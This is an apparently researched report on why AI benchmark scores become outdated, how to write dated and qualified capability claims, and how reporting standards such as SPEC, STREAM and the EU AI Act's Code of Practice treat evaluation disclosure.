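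Several weak settings together could greatly reduce a model's score. If nine independent choices each preserve 95% of its performance, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, only 39% does. The audit illustrates this with a fall from 80.8% to 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified. But only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements, and each of those three also involves a change of model. The example shows how losses might compound, but it can't be used to estimate the loss in a typical paper.

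Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with every kind of problem at once, meaning those that used a model at least 12 points behind the best, had weak or unreported settings, made a class-level claim and lacked a human comparison. In fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers met this description. If either a class-level claim or a missing comparison is enough, the share is 36.8%.

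### How large is the gap?

The headline figure depends on guesses about dates. When a paper didn't say when the test took place, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Only 746 of the 12,668 papers stated a date, so about 94% of the dates are imputed. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap |
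|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days (the headline figure) | 10.45 points |
| 365 days | 3.83 points |
| Papers with a stated date only | 3.52 points |

A gap of 3.52 points is less than half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The difference may exist because most tests happened longer before publication than the audit assumes, when the best models were weaker. Another possible reason is that researchers careful enough to give a date also choose newer models. The audit can't separate these explanations. The gap is positive under every assumption, but 10.45 is too uncertain to measure how badly researchers choose their models.

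Someone reading a paper, however, wants to know how far the tested model is from today's best one. The 14.84-point figure is close to the gap on the day of publication, and it needs almost no guesswork about when the test took place. The gap then grows as new models come out. At 12.5 points a year, a paper that tested the best model would be further behind after one year than the median paper in the audit.

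Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but the data did not confirm this. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than planned, but the result gives no reason to dismiss negative findings as the product of especially weak models.

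A large gap between the tested model and the frontier doesn't make a finding false either, as Gringras and Salahshoor warn. They did not repeat any of the studies, and a newer model might fail the same diagnosis task for the same reason. The audit shows how often readers lack evidence about current systems, and only a new test can supply that evidence.

### Successes and failures as evidence

If every model failed to solve a problem in 2024, a model released in 2025 may have solved it, so the negative finding may be out of date. A positive finding from 2024 doesn't go out of date in this way, because it will always be true that an AI system has solved the problem.

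Even at the time of the test, a failure is harder to interpret than a success, which shows that the system could do the task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on designing and describing such tests, distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A competent model may still perform badly because of a poor prompt or a missing tool, so a failure shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions.

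How much stronger a success is as evidence depends on the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. Let *s* be the chance that a model with the ability passes the test, and *f* the chance that a model without it passes anyway. Then

chance of having the ability after a pass = s ÷ (s + f)

chance of having the ability after a failure = (1 − s) ÷ ((1 − s) + (1 − f))

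Some invented values show the effect:

| Test | *s* | *f* | Chance after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor elicitation | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Good elicitation | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Good elicitation, leaked answers | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |

The usual rule that successes prove more than failures assumes that false passes are rare. Under that assumption, a pass is almost conclusive evidence that a system has an ability, even if elicitation was poor, while a failure is strong evidence that it lacks the ability only if elicitation was good. If the answers have leaked, a failure is more informative than a pass.

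GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old software flaws had affected the result. On the version with recent flaws, Astra scored 39.0%. The recent flaws may also have been harder, so exposure may not explain the whole difference. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. It couldn't have relied on leaked answers for those, so they are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

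Private items reduce this risk but do not remove it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, reports a small risk of leakage from the semi-private set, which is sent to developers' servers. The benchmark has a separate, fully private set for competitions.

A system can also genuinely succeed by a method that the test's designers did not have in mind. ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, was meant to measure the ability to reason about new problems. In its 2020 competition, the teams' programs together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible solutions. A preview of o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks in late 2024, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether that was evidence of intelligence or of a weakness in the benchmark. Either way, o3 had solved the puzzles, and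 only the broader claim about its intelligence is in dispute.

Another objection is that the success may be rare. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure, like any pass@k score, describes the model with retries.

### From 3.0% to 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 shows how quickly a claim about what AI systems cannot do can become outdated. Each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people could solve. People succeeded on 75% of their attempts at the final tasks.

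On 14 May 2025, the highest listed score on the semi-private tasks was 3.0%, achieved by o3 at medium effort. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise.

| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Medium effort |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Long reasoning; $2.20 per task |
| February 2026 | Land's system | 72.9% | Custom scaffold; $38.99 per task |
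| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | Best result at any effort level |

The December score was the highest for a commercial model in ARC Prize's review of the year. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the February system, which generates candidate solutions in several ways and then has a model judge them. The best single commercial models scored about 54% at the time, about 19 points below this purpose-built system.

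The table compares scores from different conditions. The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's launch table, which gives the best result at any effort level, while o3's score is for medium effort. These differences can't explain much of the 92-point gain. In the May 2025 list, the smaller o3-mini also scored 3.0% at high effort, and OpenAI's table gives about 90% for three Claude models. Evaluators have sent the semi-private tasks to developers' servers many times since 2025, so some leakage is possible. The claim that AI systems can't solve these puzzles could still be true only if the leakage were very extensive.

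The paper itself shows how an accurate result becomes outdated. Its current version is dated 19 January 2026, and the abstract describes the tasks as difficult for current AI systems. The highest score in its table is still 3.0%, although ARC Prize had reported 37.6% more than a month earlier. Chollet and colleagues date the table separately and refer readers to the online leaderboard for newer scores, but the abstract mentions neither the table's date nor the leaderboard.

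### A biology trial with mid-2025 models

Evaluators could give ARC-AGI-2 to new models, but repeating a test is much harder when it involves people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers ran the trial because models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

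The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

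Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

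The trial is good evidence that strong benchmark results do not guarantee a large benefit for beginners. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that AI gives beginners no help. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It found no significant difference, and it could have missed a large effect.

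The result also reflects the models available that summer, including o3, which scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools have since improved and that people may become better at using AI. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the best systems.

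The estimate of 1.4 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for current systems, but nobody can calculate a correction from other benchmarks. A better model may help a lot if the main obstacle was wrong sequences, but very little if it was a lack of manual skill. The date in the paper's title is useful because it stays with the finding whenever someone cites the full title.

### Which way the old figure errs

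The two cases need different disclaimers. For the puzzles, a writer can say that the old score is far too low and give the new one. For the trial, a writer can say that newer models exist and that their effect is unknown. "Results may vary" is uninformative because it would fit both cases equally well. A writer can make a disclaimer useful by stating what has changed since the test and which way the change probably moves the result.

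| What changed or differs | Old score as a guide to current systems |
|---|---|
| A stronger model came out | Probably too low for the best systems |
| Users have better tools, scaffolds or settings than the evaluator used | Probably too low |
| The evaluator used far more computing than a customer would | Probably too high for ordinary use |
| The organisation behind the test corrected it | Too low if the test rejected sound answers, too high if it accepted bad ones, otherwise uncertain |
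| The tested model had seen the items or could look up the answers | Probably too high for new items |
| The product differs from the tested version | Uncertain, but too high for tasks that its safeguards block |

The directions assume that a higher score is better. For an error rate, they are reversed.

A newer release doesn't always score higher. OpenAI's o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. The version that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort. Someone who relied on the preview's result would have overestimated the released product.

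If a benchmark's answers became public only after the old model finished training, the disclaimer about exposure belongs on the newer scores.

An old score can be biased in opposite directions. A coding score, for example, may understate what current systems can do because models have improved, but overstate it because the tested model had seen the fixes. A writer who doesn't know how large either effect is should mention both and say that the net effect is uncertain.

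### Do readers heed warnings?

Financial regulators have long required US mutual fund advertisements that mention past returns to state that past returns do not guarantee future ones. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested whether this warning works. They showed people advertisements for funds with high past returns and asked how likely they were to invest and what returns they expected. Some advertisements had no warning, and others displayed it with varying prominence. CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* reports that many investors ignored the warning.

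A blunter warning, that funds which beat their competitors in the past generally don't do so in the future, worked better. It still did not fully dissuade the students in the experiment, according to Dow Jones' *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010). The researchers conceded that participants probably read the advertisements more closely than people ordinarily do, so the warning may work less well in practice.

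*Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports seven experiments on the same kind of advertisement. Investors in the experiments understood the official warning but still expected a winning streak to continue, so making the wording easier to understand would not solve the problem.

In later experiments, about 1,600 US investors chose repeatedly between two funds over 60 simulated months. They could see each fund's past returns and its fees, and the fees are a much better guide to future returns. The University of Leeds' *'Past performance' disclaimer does not lead to good investment decisions* reports that the standard warning about past performance did not improve their choices. The Irish Times' *Stocktake* adds that the warning may even have encouraged people to chase past performance, and that it gives them nothing else to base a decision on.

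These experiments tested investors, and people reading about AI may behave differently. Benchmark scores are also more informative than a fund's past returns. A fund that beats its competitors has largely been lucky, as *Persistence is futile* points out, so investors should mostly ignore its past returns. But a model that solved a fresh set of problems last year can probably still solve similar ones, and a general warning might lead readers to discard a sound result along with the stale ones.

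Even so, the experiments give some reason to prefer specific wording and to offer readers something better to rely on. For an old benchmark score, that is usually a newer score on the same test. If there isn't one, the writer can at least say that the result does not cover later models. The warning should be in the same sentence as the score or the next, since a reader who sees a striking number may never reach a footnote.

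### Four claims rewritten

| Faulty claim | Dated and qualified version |
|---|---|
| AI can't solve visual puzzles that ordinary people can. | In May 2025, o3 at medium effort scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. That is far too low for current systems: OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. |
| GPT-6 Astra plays unfamiliar games almost perfectly. | In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3 with memory features that OpenAI designed for it, and 62.7% in a standard setup without them. |
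| OpenAI's best ARC-AGI score rose only from 53% in 2025 to 62.7% in 2026. | On ARC-AGI-1, o3 at medium effort scored 53.0% in May 2025, and OpenAI reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at its best effort level. Astra's 62.7% is from ARC-AGI-3, a different test. |
| AI doesn't help beginners with laboratory biology. | In a trial in summer 2025, 5.2% of beginners with access to leading AI models completed three laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit and did not cover later models. |

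In the first example, the writer could drop o3's score if the article is about what AI can do now. The old score is worth keeping in an article about the rate of progress, or as a correction for readers who remember it.

For the claim about games, a writer with more space could add that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. This comparison is easier to understand than either percentage. It also helps to say when the writer read the figures, since The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

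The third claim compares two correct scores as if they came from the same test. Its author would probably have noticed the mistake if they had written out the benchmarks' full names.

Some claims about AI systems as a class are justified. One genuine success is enough to support "At least one AI system has solved most of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks". A negative claim needs a date and a broad set of strong models, as in "none of the leading systems that ARC Prize listed in May 2025 scored above 3.0%". The audit doesn't separate conclusions like this one, based on many leading models, from those based on a single cheap model, so some of the conclusions in its 52.5% may be well supported.

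A headline has no space for all these details. The most useful are the model's name and the test date, because readers can use them to look up the rest.

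## Reporting standards and how far they are followed

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that computer companies helped create in 1988, requires any computer maker that advertises a record on its benchmarks to state when it looked up its competitors' results. SPEC's rules address many of the problems that AI scores now have. AI researchers have also proposed reporting standards, but these are voluntary, and studies have found large gaps in what developers publish.

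### What a SPEC claim must include

SPEC CPU 2026 measures how fast a computer runs 52 programs taken from demanding real applications. SPEC treats a published result as both an observation and a declaration that others can get the same performance. The tester must therefore describe every condition that affects speed, and customers must be able to obtain the same hardware and software. The tester runs each program three times and uses the median time, or twice and uses the slower time, so a single unusually fast run has little effect.

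A result can come in two versions, peak and base. For a peak result, the tester may choose the best compiler settings for each program. (A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run.) For a base result, the tester must use the same settings for every program in a group. The base result is meant for users who care about speed but don't want to tune each program. Testers may leave out the peak result, but SPEC requires anyone who quotes a measured CPU 2026 result to give the base figure.

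SPEC's fair-use rules, last updated in May 2026, apply to everyone who quotes its results in public. Writers must name a public source, give the date they retrieved the data and explain the basis of any comparison. SPEC gives the example of a company that announces a record on 28 January 2011, based on results published up to 26 January. If a competitor does better on 1 February, the company doesn't have to change its page. The claim stays true because it has a date, but someone who finds it years later has to check whether the record still stands.

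SPEC forbids comparisons between different benchmarks, and between major versions of the same one. It makes an exception for long-run trends if someone has tested a few computers on both versions and uses their results to link the scales, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for AI models. Writers must make clear that such a trend is approximate, because choosing different computers to link the scales could give different figures.

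Some of SPEC's rules cover text that people often read out of context. Researchers who can't meet its conditions, perhaps because they simulated the hardware, must say so in abstracts, tables and diagrams as well as in the main text. Anyone who estimates a CPU 2026 score must put "est." or "estimated" next to each number, not just in a footnote. A similar rule for AI would affect many of the broad claims that Gringras and Salahshoor found in abstracts.

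SPEC also publishes new tests of old computers. These must carry a note that the result may not represent what current hardware and software would achieve. Like the general warning in mutual fund advertisements, the note includes no estimate of how large the difference might be.

### What happens after a breach

SPEC has no independent auditors for its CPU benchmarks and assumes that testers are honest, but competitors can check results. If a company publishes a CPU 2026 result without marking it as an estimate, any SPEC member can ask for the raw files. The company has 10 working days to make them available, and the details then become public. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and the files show that it used 50 chips. A competitor that scored 999 with 25 chips can then point out the difference in chip count.

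When a SPEC committee finds that a result on the organisation's website broke the rules, SPEC replaces the scores with "NC", for non-compliant, and explains why at the top of the page. The company can add a note on how it has fixed the problem, and it can appeal. SPEC keeps the page up to preserve the history.

In its best-known recent case, in early 2024, SPEC objected to a version of Intel's compiler that appeared to contain an optimisation aimed at one workload. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added a note to more than 2,600 results and stopped publishing new ones that used this compiler version. According to SPEC's page for an affected result from December 2022, the result remains in the database for historical reference.

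The 2026 rules ban "benchmark specials", methods tuned so narrowly to the benchmark that they wouldn't reasonably apply to other software. A company can defend a method by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of 10 runs with and without it. Other evidence can still count against the method, such as proof that it recognises the benchmark by name. AI evaluators do something similar when they write new problems to see whether a high score on an old test carries over.

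SPEC reviews the results on its website but doesn't guarantee their accuracy and leaves the submitter responsible for them. The system also depends on competitors who have the knowledge and motive to read each other's files.

### AI scores under similar rules

Many of the scores in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra would be peak results under SPEC's definitions, because OpenAI publishes the highest score achieved at any effort level. Base results would all use the same effort level.

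The two ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to classify. Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness looks like a base result. Its 99.9% with memory features looks like a peak result, but it could arguably count as base too, because OpenAI's memory features were the same for every game. A SPEC base result rules out only tuning for individual programs, and manufacturers still choose the settings common to all of them. The hand-made harness that worked on one familiar game but not on an unfamiliar one would be a closer match for a peak result.

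SPEC's rules would still forbid a table that puts Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's score from the other harness. SPEC's examples of violations include a company using base results for some computers and peak results for others without explanation.

OpenAI measured Astra's 100% on ExploitBench without the model's production safeguards. SPEC requires that customers can obtain the tested system, so under its rules the score would need to be marked as an estimate unless customers could soon get that version. But a test without safeguards is often more useful than a test of the product for judging how dangerous the model could be.

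SPEC can enforce its rules because it owns its benchmarks, licenses them and holds the trademarks. Many AI benchmarks are available for anyone to download, and people can publish scores without agreeing to any rules. ARC Prize and Epoch AI have more control over their private test items because they run many of the tests themselves. Old AI results are also harder to reproduce than old SPEC results. Someone may still be able to assemble a ten-year-old computer from a list of parts, but outsiders can't retest a model that its developer has withdrawn.

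### What the AI standards ask for

STREAM, a standard for reporting AI models' results on chemical and biological tests, is the most detailed attempt to set similar expectations for AI developers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It covers benchmarks of knowledge that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, but the researchers expect much of it to suit other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

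The checklist has 28 questions. Some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for grading by a model, so a developer has to answer no more than 23 for a typical test. The developer should explain which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how many items the test has, which exact model version it tested, how it elicited the model's performance and whether safeguards were on. A model tested only with safeguards on may look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

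STREAM also covers interpretation, asking developers what evidence would have changed their conclusion, what they expect of models in the near future and whether anyone involved disagreed about the results. A good STREAM assessment doesn't mean the test itself was good, since the standard covers only reporting. The summary checklist has no question about the test date or whether the model had seen the items in training. Readers can roughly infer the test date from a system card's publication date, but they need a separate explanation of whether the model had seen the items.

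Gringras and Salahshoor wrote VERSIO-AI for academic papers, mainly studies that test a named, off-the-shelf model on an applied task. Its 13 items concentrate on the model version and settings. Medical researchers already have checklists for clinical trials and prediction models, including TRIPOD-LLM, which has 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Authors could add VERSIO-AI to one of those or use it alone. It is still a candidate specification, which Gringras and Salahshoor opened for 60 days of public comment. They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure.

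*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects results, benchmark descriptions and model details from public sources, so authors don't have to fill in another form. The software matches different names for the same model and displays the combined record. For example, if a source lists a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH", the record shows that the test was MATH-500, that the score measures accuracy, and that the company Artificial Analysis reported it.

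Readers can choose between two views of each record. The research view lists the missing settings. The summary view, intended for regulators and other non-technical readers, might explain that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model. Reuel and colleagues based the design on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with 12 people who run evaluations, build AI systems or work on policy. Some interviewees praised the result, but the team has not yet systematically tested whether it helps readers understand scores better.

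Government guidance, such as NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2), is written more for the people who run the tests. The international network's July 2026 guide covers how to run and record a test but not how to interpret the result, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still draw too broad a conclusion from the score.

| Standard | Main users | What it asks for | Treatment of gaps |
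|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | Computer makers and anyone who quotes a result | Full test conditions, the base result, a source and a date | Members can demand the raw files; SPEC can void a result |
| STREAM | Developers who write model reports, and outside reviewers | Threat, scoring, elicitation, performance, baselines and interpretation | Reviewers give full, partial or no credit |
| VERSIO-AI | Academic authors, journals and funders | 13 items, mainly on model version and settings | Editors and reviewers would enforce it |
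| Evaluation Cards | Researchers, regulators and other readers | Benchmark documentation, test settings and who reported the result | The software displays what is missing but gives no grade |
| International network's guide | Evaluators | Full logs, model version, provider, test code and settings | Interpretation is out of scope |

### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests in those reports, two of the three researchers made independent assessments. All three then discussed the assessments and sent their summaries to the companies for comment.

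Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have disproved its conclusions.

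OpenAI's report on o3 left out a detail that affected how readers would judge progress. The report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later tested both models on a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been close to its ceiling for these models, even at 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's figures could wrongly have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. OpenAI could not have warned readers that it had departed from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published that method after the o3 report.

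Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts to Google's chart and found that the model did better than the experts on three of six tests and about as well on the other three. The added scores make the results easier to interpret, but the comparison on the virology test favors the model because the experts answered a harder version than Gemini did.

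Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed planning, so a high score was hard to interpret.

All three researchers had helped create STREAM, so this was not an independent test of the standard. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and other companies had published less or nothing. The results therefore probably make the industry's reporting in spring 2025 look better than it was. The reports came out before STREAM, so the study can't show whether developers have followed the standard since.

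### A launch announcement from 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra is shorter than a system card, but several of STREAM's questions also apply to its benchmark scores. For OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI discloses the number of tasks, the scoring method, its changes to the standard test and a competitor's score. It also discloses that its safeguards were off for ExploitBench. It reports elicitation less well, because it gives the best score at any effort level and readers can't tell which setting produced it.

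Some of the most important details appear far from the number that people repeat. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 harness is mentioned in a footnote, and FrontierMath's version number is in a chart label. A checklist that only requires details to appear somewhere in the document would count both as reported. SPEC's rule on base results is stricter because it requires the base figure to appear in the public claim itself.

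### What 102,000 results leave out

Reuel and colleagues measured reporting on a much larger scale, using a database of about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method.

For 96.5% of these combinations, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Ordinary benchmarks have only two such settings. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of combinations, and the limit on the length of the model's answer was missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents also need a description of the scaffold's plan and limits, and none of the agent results had either.

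These figures measure what the database contains, which may be less than the evaluators published. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. On average, the outside results included 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' results included 0.0%. Developers may well disclose less, but a figure of zero suggests that the software also missed settings described in the text of long reports. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record itself. Manually checking a sample of system cards would help settle the question.

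Some missing settings also matter more than others. Epoch's tests suggest that the scaffold can matter far more than the temperature, but an evaluator who described the scaffold in detail and left out the temperature would still be among the 96.5%.

The benchmarks themselves were also thinly documented. The median benchmark had the equivalent of three complete fields out of the 28 that Reuel and colleagues looked for (10.7%). Part of the gap again comes from the method, because much of this information comes from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. A benchmark with an excellent paper but no generated description would therefore look poorly documented.

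The finding that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs have results from only one party depends less on missing fields. Most of these single reports seem to come from outside evaluators, since results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of those on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

When different organisations did report the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results (51.9%). Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Others probably come from differences in providers, prompts and scaffolds, but most settings are missing, so a reader can't tell which. The 181 groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the database, so we can't infer that half of all other scores would change by that much in a second test.

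A broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, points in the same direction. It scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, well beyond benchmarks. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, an annual review of the field, as reporting that the average score fell from 58 to 40 between the transparency index's last two releases. The fall alone doesn't show that the same developers disclosed less about test conditions, because the average can also fall when the index adds companies or stricter criteria.

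### Reasons to withhold details

Developers have good reasons to keep some test details private. Publishing a question about weapons production with its answer could help someone build a weapon. Even saying which tasks a model does well could draw attention to a promising method. Published items can also end up in training data, which spoils the test for later models. And a detailed account of a scaffold or training method may give competitors work that took months to develop.

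The argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't check a safety claim without knowing how the test worked. McCaslin and colleagues point to industries in which companies hid or distorted evidence, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests and Merck's handling of heart risks from the painkiller Vioxx. These cases show why a company's own assurance isn't enough, but they are a weaker argument for a checklist, because a company willing to falsify data can also fill in a form falsely. Detailed reporting is better at exposing honest mistakes and selective presentation.

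Many of the gaps in the 2025 reports had little to do with secrecy. The o3 and Claude reports left out confidence intervals for the virology test, and the Gemini report left out the human scores that the other two included. None of these figures would help anyone make a weapon or copy a model. The same is usually true of the number of items, the number of runs and the date of the test.

STREAM recommends confidential review for sensitive details. The developer gives the withheld material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Reed and colleagues gave full credit for details handled this way. Readers have to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer should state what it saw and, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the developer could veto its conclusions.

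A developer can also publish a single example question with the dangerous parts removed. This does very little harm to a private benchmark and lets readers judge how difficult the test is. An example from Anthropic's 33 questions would have shown whether the model was recalling facts or planning. If even that is too risky, the developer can describe the type of question and give the number of items, the score and its margin of error.

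SPEC's rule on raw files is harder to copy for AI tests because the full log may contain every question and answer, whereas a computer maker loses little when competitors read its compiler settings. A benchmark's owner could instead let a few named reviewers read the logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish their findings. That would protect the questions and answers, but far fewer people could find mistakes.

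### Why long checklists go unused

Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier documentation schemes failed to spread because they created too much work. An evaluator may have to enter the same details in a system card, a benchmark form and a risk-management document, and the results still can't be compared because the forms differ. Developers also write reports under pressure to release the model. McCaslin and colleagues tried to reduce the work with a three-page template and example answers.

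McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as a standard that has benefited its field, which suggests that checklists can succeed. Journals can refuse a paper that leaves out required details, and Gringras and Salahshoor want editors to use this power to enforce VERSIO-AI. A company that publishes a system card on its own website doesn't need an editor's approval, so this approach would work better for academic papers than for product launches.

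Automatic collection removes most of the form-filling, but it can't recover details that nobody has published. Reuel and colleagues kept one voluntary field, where developers can say whether a model or benchmark is maintained, retired or replaced by a newer version. At the time of the study, this field was empty for every benchmark in the database, although filling it in would take a few seconds and would help readers spot old results.

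## Legal duties and liability for capability claims

Developers can ignore a voluntary standard such as STREAM without breaking the law, but disclosure laws require some of them to test their models and report the results to a regulator or the public. Consumer protection laws make companies liable for misleading claims, whether or not they had to publish anything.

The two kinds of law guard against opposite errors, understating and overstating what a system can do. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge helps a developer release a model, while a high score for accuracy helps a company sell a product.

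### Model evaluations under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest testing duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods but gives little detail. A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts supplies much of the missing detail.

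According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show compliance by following it, and others must do so in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories.

Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have three qualities. The definitions below come from the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

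| Quality | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test | Large enough samples, significance tests, repeated runs, keeping test data out of training |
| External validity | The result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real conditions |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | Reproduction by outsiders, or secure release of the data and code to the EU's AI Office |

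Appendix 3 sets no minimum number of items and no maximum margin of error, so developers still have to judge what is adequate. It is more specific about elicitation, which must at least match both what likely misusers could get out of the model and the tools and scaffolds ordinary customers would use. If criminals could give a model tools and many attempts, a low score from one attempt without tools would not be enough.

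Evaluators also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the score. Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless the developer searched properly for them and found none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been assessed.

To use the "similarly safe" exception, a developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the old one on suitable benchmarks. Saturation could make this condition too easy to meet, since even a much more capable model could hardly beat an old score of 99%. The code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error. The developer must also have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk.

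### Who sees the results in Europe

Developers that follow the code send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model. It includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and describes how the evaluators ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's performance. It also compares the scores with human baselines where these apply, and with other model versions and test settings. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, which would give officials the kind of example that Anthropic's report on its 33 biology questions lacked.

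The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. Developers must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. The summary needs only a high-level description of the risk assessment, so the public may learn that a developer tested a model's knowledge of virology without learning the score.

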